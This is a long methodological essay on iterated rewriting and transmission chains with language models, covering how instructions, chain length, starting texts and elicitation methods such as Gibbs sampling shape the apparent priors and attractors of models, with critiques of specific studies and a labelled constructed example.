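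Ghafouri and Ferrara correctly point out that differences between instructions can't have caused the pattern, since they kept the instruction constant. But the instruction itself still could have. At the end, they used a second instruction that asked the model to present the final text to a human reader, and the number of surviving details barely changed (from 8.7 to 8.8). By then the lost details were no longer in the text. Testing whether the intended reader matters would require using that instruction from the first step.

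*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, suggests that the problem is widespread. By its count, 50.6% of the prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. One study of how beliefs converge used a prompt that included the instruction to "demonstrate confirmation bias". The audit also reports that message decay in a telephone game disappeared or reversed once the simulation met its standards. Those standards cover the agents' backgrounds and memories as well as their instructions, so the result can't be attributed to the prompt alone.

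The two readings make different predictions:

- If loose instructions reveal a preference, several loose instructions with little wording in common should lead to the same place. A tight instruction should lead there too, only more slowly.
- If the instruction requests the drift, the endpoint should follow the request. Replacing "original" with "faithful", or asking for a continuation that keeps the argument going, should move it.

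The results from Perez and colleagues fit a mixture of the two readings. The two looser tasks ended at about the same level of positivity, which fits the first reading. But the attractor for the tight task, "rephrase", was both weaker and less positive, so the task did more than slow the chain down.

### Four control chains

Running a few extra chains would settle much of this. The order below is useful because each result helps to interpret the next.

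1. **Copy the text exactly.** Any change here comes from the procedure: a length limit that cuts off the text, an added introduction, a slip in sampling. Even rare slips matter. If 1% of copies contain one, about 40% of chains will have been altered after 50 steps. A clean result also shows that the model can pass the text on intact.
2. **Rewrite, but preserve the property.** For a study of forcefulness, the instruction would be to rephrase the text and keep it exactly as forceful as it is now. If the drift stops, the model could hold the property steady and simply didn't when nobody mentioned it. If the drift continues, either the model is pulling against the instruction or it can't judge forcefulness. Asking it to rate some texts separately would help to tell these apart.
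3. **Push the property each way.** Starting from a text of middling forcefulness, one instruction asks for a more forceful version and the other for a less forceful one. If the score rises by 2 in the first case and falls by 4 in the second, the model gives way more easily in one direction. One step is enough, since repeated pushing will drive any text to the end of the scale.
4. **Give no instruction.** This shows what happens when the researcher asks for nothing, though it is harder to arrange than it sounds.

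A model that stops drifting in the second control still has a tendency that matters in practice. Most people who ask a chatbot to rewrite something say nothing about forcefulness, so they will get the model's default behavior. But it would be misleading to describe that default as a value the model keeps regardless of instructions.

Few chain studies include controls like these. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026), a study of how AI agents pass on what they have learned about a task, adds two controls that separate losses caused by the chain from losses in the message. It notes that neither control would be easy to run with people.

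Another simple check is to show a model the instructions and ask what the experiment is about. In the PIMMUR audit, six leading models from 2026 identified the purpose of a simulation from its instructions alone 65.2% of the time. Models from about a year earlier did so 50.8% of the time on a smaller set. A model that recognises an experiment when asked doesn't necessarily change its behaviour to fit the hypothesis, but a prompt that reveals the hypothesis needlessly adds that risk.

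### Chains without an instruction

The cleanest instruction-free chains come from an older kind of model. BERT, released in 2018, doesn't write text from left to right. Its developers trained it to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, used this to build a chain with no prompt at all:

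1. Start with a sentence.
2. Hide one word, chosen at random.
3. Draw a replacement from BERT's probabilities for that position.
4. Repeat, thousands of times.

BERT learned to predict each word separately, so its predictions may not fit together into one consistent set of probabilities for whole sentences. If a chain visits the positions in a fixed order, the endpoint distribution may depend on that order. Choosing positions at random gives a single endpoint distribution, which provably approaches the true distribution of sentences as the model learns its training text better. "Prior" here means the probability BERT gives to each possible sentence, not a moral or political leaning.

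In practice the chains got stuck. Once a sentence contained "Papua New Guinea", none of the name's three words was likely to change while the other two stayed. Some chains repeated one sentence for 5,000 rounds. Yamakoshi and colleagues added a 0.1% chance per round of blanking the whole sentence and starting over. They also threw away the first 1,000 rounds, then kept one sentence every 500 rounds.

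They then did something that studies of rewriting chains almost never can, and compared the endpoint with a known target, the text BERT was trained on. The ranking of words by frequency in the chain's sentences correlated at 0.75 with the ranking in the training text. The chains did overproduce nouns and underproduce verbs, and 1,016 people rated the shorter sentences about 10 points less natural than Wikipedia's on a 100-point scale. ("She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters" was one of the worse ones.)

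A rival method used the same BERT probabilities but accepted or rejected each change according to a score for the whole sentence. Its correlation was only 0.48. The procedure therefore had a large effect on the output even with the same model and no prompt, so removing the prompt doesn't remove every source of artifacts.

None of this carries over neatly to current chatbots. Yamakoshi and colleagues note that a model that writes from left to right, such as GPT-2, doesn't need such a chain, because running it forward already produces samples from its prior. This is the simplest instruction-free test for a base model. An instruction-tuned model is harder to test without instructions, because it will probably reply to a bare text sent as a user's message, which turns the chain into a conversation. The software may also add a hidden system prompt. Researchers should therefore report "no instruction"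 as one more task.

### What instruction tuning moved

Comparing a base model with its tuned version is another way to look for the source of a preference. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, tuning led to shorter and more difficult texts but did not greatly shift the positions for toxicity or positivity.

It is slightly surprising that tuning did not raise the positivity attractor, because a common explanation for chatbots' cheerfulness is that developers train them on human ratings and people like cheerful answers. Perez and colleagues suggest that the base models were already close to human preferences on both positivity and toxicity, perhaps because developers had filtered the training text. Nearly every chain also ends at the bottom of the toxicity scale, so tuning may have had little room to lower toxicity further.

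A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the same prompt gives the two models different tasks. A tuned model treats "Your task is to rephrase this text" as a request, while a base model treats it as the opening of a document and writes a plausible continuation. That could be a rephrased text, more instructions, or an answer followed by something unrelated. Base models are also less likely to stop, which alone might explain the difference in length.

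A fairer comparison would give both models a few examples of a text followed by its rephrased version, so that the base model can pick up the task from the pattern. It would also report how often each model did the task. The positivity result is only a weak reason to doubt the usual story about tuning, because it comes from two pairs of models from 2023 and 2024 and includes no such check.

### A constructed example: softening a moral argument

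This example uses invented numbers to show how a researcher could estimate how much of a change comes from the model and how much from the instruction. The starting text argues that factory farming is an atrocity and that everyone who pays for it shares the guilt. Readers rate its forcefulness 9 out of 10. Two models each rewrite the text under three instructions, with 20 chains of 30 steps for each combination of model and instruction. The table shows the average change in the forcefulness score.

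| Instruction | Model A | Model B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase without changing the meaning | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Pass on the important points | −3 | −5 | −4 |
| Write a new argument inspired by this one | −4 | −8 | −6 |
| Average | −3 | −5 | −4 |

On average, model B softens the text by 2 points more than model A, and the loosest instruction softens it by 4 points more than the tightest, which is to rephrase. If these two effects simply added up, the text would lose 1 point when model A rephrases it and 3 points when model B does. In fact it loses 2 points with either model. Model and instruction therefore interact, with no difference between the models under the tightest instruction and a 4-point difference under the loosest.

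The squared distances of the cells from the overall average of −4 add up to 26. The instruction accounts for 16 of this (62%), the model for 6 (23%) and the interaction for 4 (15%). These percentages depend heavily on which instructions the researcher picked, so they don't establish that softening is mostly due to the prompt. Three wordings of "write a new argument" would each give about −4 and −8, and the model would seem to explain nearly all the variation. With three wordings of "rephrase", the two models would look the same.

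The calculation also divides up only the differences between cells, so it doesn't explain the 4 points that the text loses on average. That loss could come from a tendency the models share or from something the instructions share, and the controls can help distinguish the two. Suppose both models copy the text perfectly, but when they are told to rephrase it and keep it just as forceful, model A stays at 9 and model B falls to 6. Model A's softening was then a default that one sentence in the prompt can switch off. Model B still softens the text somewhat despite an instruction against it, which is much better evidence of a tendency in the model (provided that it can recognise a forceful argument).

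Twenty chains per cell are enough to detect effects this large. If the standard deviation across chains is 2, each cell's average has a standard error of about 0.45. The gap between the models grows by 4 points from the tightest instruction to the loosest, with a standard error of about 0.9.

Even then, the final text might still condemn factory farming, just more politely. The researcher needs to score the text's position separately and test an equally forceful argument for the other side. If both arguments lose 4 points, the model is softening both sides. If the attack on factory farming loses 6 and the defence loses 2, the model is favouring the defence.

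### Assigned values in a simulated society

Sometimes the instruction assigns the values directly. Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026), in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*, built about 1,200 personas from respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The survey places people on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from "survival" (economic and physical security first) to "self-expression". The personas met in pairs and discussed topics such as retirement ages and farm prices, carrying a summary of their earlier conversations. The question of whether the resulting values belong to the model or the prompt arises here too, although this isn't a transmission chain.

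| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed assigned values in first two conversations (strict scoring) | 44.2% | 44.6% | 32.1% |
| Drifted afterwards (strict scoring) | 1.9% | 3.9% | 6.4% |
| Balanced on both scales (19.8% assigned) | 13.0% | 7.7% | 6.6% |
| Traditional and survival-oriented (10.3% assigned) | 18.4% | 37.2% | 39.2% |

The last two rows show a population quite unlike the one the researchers assigned, even though the second row alone would suggest that the models preserve values very well. Both results are possible because the drift measure compares a persona's later conversations with its first ones, not with its assignment. With GPT-4o, the traditional and survival-oriented group grew by 8.1 percentage points. If only 1.9% of personas drifted, drift can explain at most 1.9 of those points, so most of the distortion must have been there from the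 start.

The drift figures are probably somewhat low because Atif and colleagues compared the first two conversations with the whole history, which includes those two, and personas had only about six conversations on average. The prompt also restated the persona and its record each time, which would reduce drift in most models. But drift would have to be several times higher to change the conclusion, so the models still seem to fail mainly at carrying out the persona.

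It is still unclear why the models failed. Atif and colleagues think that habits from training overrode the assigned values. Parts of the prompt may also have conflicted. Telling a persona to be persuasive was the strongest predictor of failure in all three models, and multiplied the odds of failure by about five for GPT-4o. When Atif and colleagues removed the demographic details and left only the values, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 44.2% to 71%. But some of that gain may come from the choice of personas. The second test used 82 personas, spread evenly over all combinations of values, so it probably contained fewer of the balanced personas that the models did worst on.

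The scoring could also account for part of the shift. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged which values each persona expressed, and its agreement with two human annotators was modest (0.41 on a scale where 1 is perfect). Almost anyone discussing unemployment benefits or farm prices will talk about economic security, and a judge could easily mistake the topic for a survival-oriented outlook. Running the same judge on discussions of these topics by real people whose survey answers are known would show how much of the shift comes from the models playing the personas.

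## Chain length and starting text

With the same model, instruction and temperature, a chain stopped at step 10 can give a different result from one run to step 500. Before drawing conclusions from the last text, a researcher needs to check that the chain has settled, meaning that the distribution of outputs no longer changes from step to step and that chains started from different texts have reached the same distribution. The distribution can easily stop changing while still depending on the starting text.

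### Stopping without converging

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference ten times each. At temperature 0, the average edit distance between successive versions fell from 0.059 at step 1 to 0.0003 at step 10, and GPT-5.5 returned every abstract unchanged at least once.

Each of these chains stopped near its starting text, so the 50 abstracts on different subjects did not turn into the same abstract. The prompt also encouraged the chains to stop, because it told the model to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues describe the process as relaxation toward a region of text that the model prefers. That may be right, but the edit distances would look the same if the model had run out of things to correct.

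They also propose ending the chain once two steps in a row each have an edit distance below 0.02 and change the word count by less than 3%. This stopping rule is sensible for somebody polishing an abstract, but it is a weak test of whether a chain has settled, because small changes can add up. A chain that rewrote a previously unchanged 1.5% of the text at each step would meet this rule after two steps, yet it could replace three quarters of the text in 50 steps.

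An unchanged step also doesn't mean that the chain has finished. At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts had at least one step that changed nothing, but only 56% stayed the same at the last step. So at least 38% went through a step unchanged and then changed again later.

*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for a loop that alternates between generating an image and describing it. Consecutive outputs were highly similar from about the second step, which the paper interprets as a sign of rapid convergence. However, a slowly drifting loop would also produce highly similar consecutive outputs.

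### Tests that compare steps

Zhu and Griffiths tested their 12-step chains for convergence with the Mann-Whitney test, which mainly detects shifts up or down. By this test, the chains for men's lifespans converged at step 2 and those for film earnings at step 11, which left only step 12 to confirm the film result.

A non-significant result isn't evidence of equality. There may have been too few chains to detect a difference, or the chains may have moved too little between the steps compared.

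Suppose that 100 chains start two standard deviations from their endpoint and cover 10% of the remaining distance at each step. The first step moves their average by 0.2 standard deviations. A test that compares two neighbouring steps would miss this change about 70% of the time, even if the two sets of values were independent. A researcher could then conclude that the chains had settled when 90% of the distance remained.

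A better test of whether chains have settled compares steps that are far apart, with the largest change that counts as no change chosen in advance. For positivity, a researcher might require the 95% interval for the change between steps 25 and 50 to lie within 0.1 of zero. If scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 and are uncorrelated between the two steps, 100 chains give an interval of about ±0.14 even when the averages are identical. That is too wide to meet the requirement, so the study would need about 200 chains.

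Over 50 steps, Perez and colleagues compared the texts at each later step with those at step 1, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Unlike the Mann-Whitney test, it can detect scores spreading out equally in both directions, as they did in the coin chains. In most conditions the p-values fell as the chains went on, more often for "take inspiration" and "continue" than for "rephrase".

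The experiment tested whether one rewrite is enough to predict the result of many, and the results are good evidence that it often isn't. They don't show that the chains settled, because a low p-value at step 50 means only that the scores have moved since step 1. The scores could still be moving.

High p-values are also hard to interpret. With 100 texts at each step, the gap has to reach about 0.19 to be significant. If one chain in ten had switched from a cheerful text to a gloomy one, the gap would be about 0.10, and the test would usually miss it. All 49 comparisons also use the same texts from step 1, so a long run of low p-values is much weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent.

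### Slow switching

Both kinds of test can fail badly when texts form groups that chains rarely leave. Suppose there are two groups, hopeful and bleak, and a chain crosses from one to the other with probability 0.001 per step in either direction. Each step then multiplies the starting difference by 1 − 0.002, or 0.998, so about 90% of it remains after 50 steps (0.998^50 ≈ 0.90).

| Step | Starting difference left | Hopeful texts, if all chains start hopeful | Hopeful texts, if 80% start hopeful |
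|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50 | 90% | 95% | 77% |
| 500 | 37% | 68% | 61% |
| 2,000 | 2% | 51% | 51% |

The endpoint is half and half because the transition rule treats the two groups alike. But a researcher who starts with 80% hopeful texts will see 77% at step 50, and neither test could detect that small a change with 100 chains. The 77% mostly reflects the choice of starting texts, but the researcher could easily mistake it for a strong preference in the model for hopeful texts. If the starting texts are split evenly, the overall proportion stays the same on average, so a test across steps has no change to detect, however slowly the chains switch between groups.

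Seeing no switches is only mildly reassuring. A hundred chains of 50 steps give 5,000 opportunities to switch. If no chain switches, the rate is probably below 0.0006 per step. But a rate of 0.0006 in each direction would still halve the starting difference in about 580 steps.

At step 50, 95% of the chains that started hopeful are hopeful, compared with 5% of those that started bleak. The starting text therefore still matters at that point, though these figures don't show whether the chains are slow to change or permanently stuck. The positivity scores of the two Llama models, which ended up in two groups, would be a natural place to look for this effect. Perez and colleagues published the texts from every step, so it should not be difficult to count how often a chain changes group.

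### Many starts and many repeats

It follows that a chain study needs starting texts spread widely over the property of interest, and several runs from each. With m runs per text, the calculation at any step is:

1. Find the variance of the scores among runs from the same text, and average it over the texts. Call this W.
2. Find the average score for each starting text, and the variance of those averages. Call this B.
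3. Subtract W/m from B, because chance alone makes the averages differ by about that much.
4. Divide the result by itself plus W. This is the share of the variation that the starting text explains.

Take ten runs per text. If B is 0.105 and W is 0.05 at step 10, the starting text explains 0.100/0.150, or 67%. If B has fallen to 0.006 and W to 0.04 by step 50, it explains about 5%. The two quantities are also worth reading separately:

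| Variation between starts | Variation within a start | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Large | The chains have forgotten the start and vary widely |
| Small | Small | The chains have converged on a narrow range, or the score is at its floor |
| Large | Small | Each text has its own resting place, as with the GPT-5.5 abstracts |
| Large | Large | The chains need more steps, or there are several groups |

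The number of repeats matters because rare outcomes are easy to miss. If 10% of the chains from a given text end up somewhere unusual, the chance of seeing none of them is 59% with five chains and 7% with 25. Perez and colleagues ran five chains per text. Zhu and Griffiths ran 25 per starting point for the causal task, but for everyday quantities they started every chain for a given quantity from the same upper limit, so different starting points can't be compared for those quantities.

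Running many chains also shows how many different endings they reach. *Mutation Without Variation* describes an experiment in which 700 separate chains, alternating between text and images, ended in just 12 visual motifs. Much of the variety was lost, but the chains did not all end in the same place, so it would be useful to know whether the same starting text always leads to the same motif.

Chains with different starting texts can score the same at one step and differ again later. Geng and colleagues point out that, under a fixed transition rule, two distributions of complete texts never become easier to tell apart. This doesn't hold for scores. Chains started from a eulogy and a product review could be equally positive at step 20, then drift in opposite directions. The comparison should therefore cover several late steps instead of just the last one.

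### A settled score and a changing text

Thousands of different texts can have the same positivity, so the scores may settle while the wording, or even the subject, keeps changing. Most of the 500-step GPT-4o mini chains that Geng and colleagues ran were still producing new sentences at the end. This could happen even if the distribution had settled, provided it covered a very large number of sentences.

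They therefore tried a more demanding test. For each chain, they took the ten or so sentences it visited most often, grouped the rest together, and used the first half of the chain to estimate the probabilities of moving between them. They then calculated the endpoint distribution from these probabilities and compared it with the sentence frequencies in the second half. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap, the mismatch was between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the type of text. Reusing the sentence frequencies from the first half predicted the second half better, with a mismatch of 0.25 to 0.33.

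Geng and colleagues concluded that the chains had not settled after 500 steps. Some of the mismatch must be noise, since 250 steps provide little data for estimating more than a hundred transition probabilities. Still, the test does not support treating the text at step 50 as a draw from an endpoint distribution.

This matters less when a study makes claims only about tone, because only the tone has to settle. A study of which facts or arguments survive has to track those as well.

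### What shows up only in long chains

In their main experiment, Mohamed and colleagues sent 150 documents from each of three collections through 100 round trips of translation, with one model doing all the work in each chain. They summarised the loss of factual accuracy as an average gradient, which is more negative when accuracy falls faster:

| Collection | Llama 3.1 8B, French | Llama 3.1 8B, Thai | Mistral 7B, French | Mistral 7B, Thai |
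|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | −0.004 | −0.018 | −0.007 | −0.038 |
| Book summaries | −0.005 | −0.026 | −0.014 | −0.040 |
| Film scripts | −0.006 | −0.015 | −0.008 | −0.039 |

These can't be constant losses per round trip, because accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and a loss of 0.018 repeated 100 times would total 1.8. They are more useful for comparing rates of decline. On news, accuracy fell about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French with Llama, and 5.4 times as fast with Mistral.

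Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training, and that languages similar to English preserve more of the text. The alphabet alone can't explain the pattern, because Vietnamese uses the Latin alphabet, yet with Mistral its accuracy changed at a rate of −0.027 to −0.031, closer to the rate for Chinese than for French. Whatever the cause, the bridge language is part of the transition rule, so the rate of distortion depends on both the model and the language.

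Much of this would not have appeared in a short chain. After two round trips through Thai, the news item about the lorry driver's fine was still nearly right. By the tenth, the fine had gone to a bus. At step 50 the bus was receiving compensation, and at step 100 a small car was. An accuracy score already at its minimum would not reflect the change from bus to car.

Short chains can also give the wrong ranking of models. Perez and colleagues found that, for one starting text in the "take inspiration" task, Mistral 7B looked less toxic than Llama 3 8B after one step, but Llama was much less toxic after nine.

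One Mistral chain suddenly began to fill up with hashtags at step 14, so a ten-step chain would have ended before anything unusual happened. Text length also jumped abruptly in the other chains from the same starting text, and when it fell, it returned to about its earlier level. Perez and colleagues take this as a sign of an attractor at that length, but it looks at least as much like switching between ordinary posts and lists of hashtags.

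They filtered out the hashtags before the main analysis because these had created a few outliers, and discussed them separately. That is defensible if the aim is to measure the tone of the remaining prose. But if the aim is to learn where chains lead, a chain that ends in hashtags is an especially important result. The filter also changed only the texts they analysed, while the model still received the hashtags as input at the next step, so the filtered scores don't describe any chain that was actually run. It would be better to report the results with and without the filter, along with the number of chains affected.

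### How much happens at step 1

The first step differs from the others because it usually turns human writing into model writing. After that, the model edits text in its own style. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* suggests that a model may edit its own text even less than text from another model.

Change can be spread unevenly across a chain, as it is in the GPT-5.5 abstracts. For the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted a curve in which each step makes a constant 0.7% of small edits, plus a further change about 40% as large as the previous step's. By this curve, step 1 accounts for about 60% of all the change above the constant level.

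They also ran 15 abstracts from 2020, which changed more at step 1 than those from 2025 (0.076 against 0.059), possibly because many authors in 2025 had already polished their abstracts with a language model. The 2020 sample is too small to establish this, but a researcher who wants human starting texts should probably use ones written before chatbots became common.

If most of the change happens at step 1, a 50-step chain shows little more than a single rewrite would. But Perez and colleagues report that the difficulty of a text could survive one rewrite and then change dramatically over many. Researchers can distinguish early from late change by reporting step 1 separately and measuring later change from step 1, as their Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did. Starting some chains from model-written texts would also help. If these chains end where the others do, but without the large change at step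 1, that change in the others was mostly one of style.

### One handover or many

Repeated handovers can do damage that a single handover doesn't. The clearest evidence comes from *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, in which AI agents played 56 small text-based games with hidden rules, scoring from 0 to 5. In the basic chain, eight agents played one round each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. For comparison, a single agent played all eight rounds and remembered everything.

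All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. For four of them, the eighth agent did about as well as the single agent did after four rounds. A 300-character note is long enough to state the rules, since each game's designer had done so within that length, and agents given the designer's note nearly always succeeded.

Two control chains show where the loss comes from:

- In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier rounds and no note. If this chain matches the single agent, changing agents costs nothing.
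- In the other, each new agent still received only a 300-character note, but the agent writing it could read the complete record. Any loss here comes from squeezing the record into a short message once.

What remains is the cost of writing each note from the previous note. On the ten games where each model lost most, the average losses in points over the last four rounds were:

| Source of the loss | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra |
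|---|---|---|---|
| Changing agents | −0.49 | −0.05 | 0.30 |
| Compressing once | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Compressing repeatedly | 1.08 | 1.82 | 0.81 |

For the two stronger models, repeated compression accounted for the largest part of the loss. The sizes of the parts are probably somewhat inflated, because choosing the games with the largest losses also selects games where the basic chain was unlucky. But the finding holds over all 56 games, where letting the writer see the full record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol lost.

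The proposed explanation is that some rules take several rounds to work out. An agent that has seen only one round can't identify which observations matter, so it leaves important ones out of its note, and later agents can't recover them. Asking agents for a different kind of note barely helped.

These figures don't apply to chains that rewrite a text, since those have no problem to solve, but the same design can be used there. For example, the news article in Ghafouri and Ferrara's study lost about two thirds of its details over 100 steps. Asking the same model to summarize the original article once, at the length of the final text, would show how much of that loss comes from the length alone. A second chain could give the model both the original article and the latest version at every step. If the details then survived, the loss in the first chain would be due to repetition.

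### Choosing the starting texts

Perez and colleagues chose abstracts to cover the range of difficulty, social media comments to cover toxicity, and news articles to cover positivity and length. Wide ranges make it easier to see whether chains converge, but each range then comes mainly from one genre. If a model handles angry comments differently from abstracts because of their genre, the difference will look like an effect of toxicity.

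Ghafouri and Ferrara avoided this by writing versions of one text that differed in how certain they sounded, but all of those texts were about artificial sweeteners. A study with enough resources should use matched versions of texts on several subjects.

Perez and colleagues reran their experiment with 100 starting texts, and the result is decent evidence that 20 were enough for Llama 3 8B and the kinds of text they used. They chose the extra texts by the same procedure, so the rerun doesn't show whether chains starting from poems or legal contracts would reach the same attractor. A harder test would be to leave out one genre, estimate the attractor from the others, and use it to predict where chains from the missing genre end up.

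The length of the starting sentence can affect how varied a chain is. Geng and colleagues used the first sentence of each document to avoid cherry-picking. With sampling, GPT-4o mini tended to produce more distinct sentences over 50 steps when the starting sentence was longer. The correlation was 0.64 for the book collection but only 0.23 for film scripts. Results on how varied a model's chains are could therefore differ between two studies because one used longer starting sentences.

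In *Searching for Structure*, Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024) had models learn and pass on artificial languages. Each of the 15 simulations started with a new vocabulary of random syllables, so any structure that appeared later had to come from the process. Rewriting chains have no equally neutral start, because every readable text already has a tone.

The best substitute is to start chains on both sides of the suspected endpoint. Zhu and Griffiths began their lifespan chains from a maximum of 150 years and their film chains from 3 billion dollars, so chains that stopped too early would tend to overestimate. If they had also run a set of chains that began too low, the gap between the two sets would have shown how far the chains still were from converging.

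## Checking the endpoint against other measures of the same preference

If a model has a prior, evidence of it should also appear outside the chain. Suppose that rewriting chains settle on mildly hopeful texts. If the cause is a prior for hopeful writing, the model should also write hopefully when it has no text to rewrite, and an estimate of the prior should predict the model's new decisions. In a check of this kind, Zhu and Griffiths used GPT-4's endpoints to predict its new causal judgments, with modest success.

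When a chain disagrees with another measure, there are several possible explanations:

- **The chain is bad.** It hasn't settled, or the model doesn't follow the decision rule that the theory assumes. In the first case, chains from different starting points will usually disagree with one another too.
- **The direct question is bad.** The model gives a textbook example or a respectable answer that has little to do with how it chooses. Its answer then fails to predict its own decisions.
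- **There is no single prior to find.** Each method gives repeatable results and predicts decisions made in the same format, but not decisions made in another.

### Four ways to ask GPT-4 about colour

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024), in *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, compared four ways of finding out which colours GPT-4 associates with six objects, such as a lemon or a strawberry. They described each colour by three numbers (hue, saturation and lightness) and ran every method at temperature 1:

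1. **Direct prompting.** GPT-4 names a colour code for the object.
2. **Direct sampling.** A program picks a random colour and GPT-4 says whether it matches. The colours that get a "yes" form the estimate.
3. **Paired choice.** GPT-4 sees the current colour and a new one, usually a nearby one, and picks the better match. Its choice becomes the current colour. This is a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC.
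4. **Gibbs sampling.** The program hides one of the three numbers and GPT-4 fills it in, then the program hides another, and so on.

The last two are chains, since each answer becomes part of the next question. For the paired-choice chain to end at GPT-4's own distribution of colours, p, the model has to choose the new colour with probability

p(new) / (p(new) + p(current))

A model should therefore choose a colour 75% of the time when that colour is three times as probable as the alternative. If the model instead always picks the better match, its chain moves to the best colour and stays there.

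Harrison, Adolfi and colleagues (2020) show in *Gibbs Sampling with People* that if choices are noisy comparisons of how well each option fits, the noise acts like temperature. The chain converges to p raised to a power that grows as the noise shrinks. A model with less noisy choices will therefore seem to have a stronger prior than one with noisier choices, even if the two have the same p.

Zhu and colleagues measured the distance between each result and human data from Harrison and colleagues' experiment. The distance ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap).

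| Object | Direct prompting | Direct sampling | Paired choice | Gibbs sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Paired choice came closest for four of the six objects, but even the best distance in the table is 0.80. Some of that distance comes from sparse data. Zhu and colleagues divided the colour space into 1,800 boxes and sorted 500 colours per chain into them. If two identical distributions were spread evenly over 200 boxes, and we drew 500 colours from one and 150 from the other (about what five human chains of 30 steps provide), their formula would give a distance of roughly 0.35 instead of 0. That error is large,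 but it isn't enough to explain distances above 0.9.

The measure also penalises direct prompting, because asking for an apt colour gets a typical example rather than a distribution. If GPT-4 named the same red 500 times, and 5% of the human colours fell in the box containing that red, the distance would be 0.78 even though the answer was a good one.

A bigger limitation is that a method's agreement with human data isn't evidence that it measured GPT-4 correctly, since GPT-4 may not associate colours with objects as people do. The human data also come from the end of a chain, and researchers averaged several people's answers at each step, which narrows the result. Comparing the four methods with one another would have tested more directly whether GPT-4 has one set of colour associations.

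A chain that settles quickly does not necessarily end closer to the human data. Gibbs sampling typically settled within ten steps and paired choice was the slowest to settle, yet paired choice ended closer for most objects. Harrison and colleagues found the opposite in people, who produced better colours by moving a slider along one dimension than by choosing between two colours. One possible reason is that GPT-4 fills in its best guess for the number instead of sampling one. The Gibbs chain would then be a search for the best colour, which would explain why it settled so fast.

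### Answers that fit no single distribution

Gibbs sampling assumes that a model's answers to different questions are consistent with each other. *Structured Inference with Large Language Gibbs* (Choi, Gouk and Whitammer, 2026) examines what happens when they aren't. In its method, a model describes something using several variables, such as a cat's age, breed, coat and hours of sleep. The program picks one variable at random, lists the others in random order, and has the model fill in the missing one. It repeats this many times.

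The answers fit one joint distribution only if they are consistent in both directions. Suppose a model makes 80% of texts hopeful when told they are long and 50% when told they are short. When given the tone and asked for the length, it picks "long" half the time, whether the tone is hopeful or not. No joint distribution could produce both sets of answers, because if tone depends on length, length must also depend on tone.

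As with BERT's separate predictions for each word, the chain still has an endpoint, but it can depend on the order of the updates:

| Procedure | Share of long texts that are hopeful |
|---|---|
| Alternate, and record after updating tone | 80% |
| Alternate, and record after updating length | 65% |
| Pick the variable to update at random | 72.5% |

Overall, 65% of the texts are hopeful in all three cases, so a researcher who looked only at tone would notice nothing wrong.

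The order in which the prompt lists the other variables can also affect the model's answers, so Choi and colleagues shuffle it. They prove that if neither this order nor the choice of which variable comes last affects the model's probabilities, the chain ends at the same distribution the model produces by writing all the variables in a single pass, in random order. They stress that real models generally don't meet these conditions. If the chain has settled, a gap between it and the single pass is therefore a sign that the model's answers are incoherent.

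They measured accuracy, but not how far the order moves an endpoint. Two base models judged whether claims were true, in groups of 64. The claims came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and from proposed solutions to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each result is a majority vote over 25 rounds.

| Method | TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA, OLMo 3 32B | GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K, OLMo 3 32B |
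|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, fixed order | 0.714 | 0.696 | 0.757 | 0.783 |
| One pass, random order | 0.720 | 0.706 | 0.792 | 0.803 |
| Gibbs chain | 0.744 | 0.776 | 0.888 | 0.869 |

The chain beat a single pass every time, by up to 10 percentage points over the random order. Order had a larger effect in the instruction-tuned Llama, where shuffling raised accuracy from 0.741 to 0.835 with groups of only four maths claims.

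This is good evidence that a chain can elicit more from a model than a single pass does. The result may not hold for values, because the questions tested here have right answers, which make the judgments more consistent. A study of tone also has no right answers to use in checking whether the chain or the single pass is closer to the truth.

#### What accepting or rejecting repairs

Choi and colleagues also tried chains in which the model judges a proposed value instead of writing one. In one version, it picks the more plausible of the current value and a random candidate. In the other, it decides whether to bet a random amount between $0 and $100 on the candidate, for a payout of $100. If the candidate is three times as plausible as the current value, the model should accept any bet below $75, and therefore accept 75% of the time.

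These variants are meant to correct for how instruction tuning distorts a model's probabilities. Betting needs only a yes or no at each price, so it works with greedy decoding. But neither variant makes incompatible answers compatible, and both assume that the model judges plausibility accurately. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct bet on samples from simple distributions, it seemed to accept or reject bets at random. A larger OLMo model did better when it reasoned step by step.

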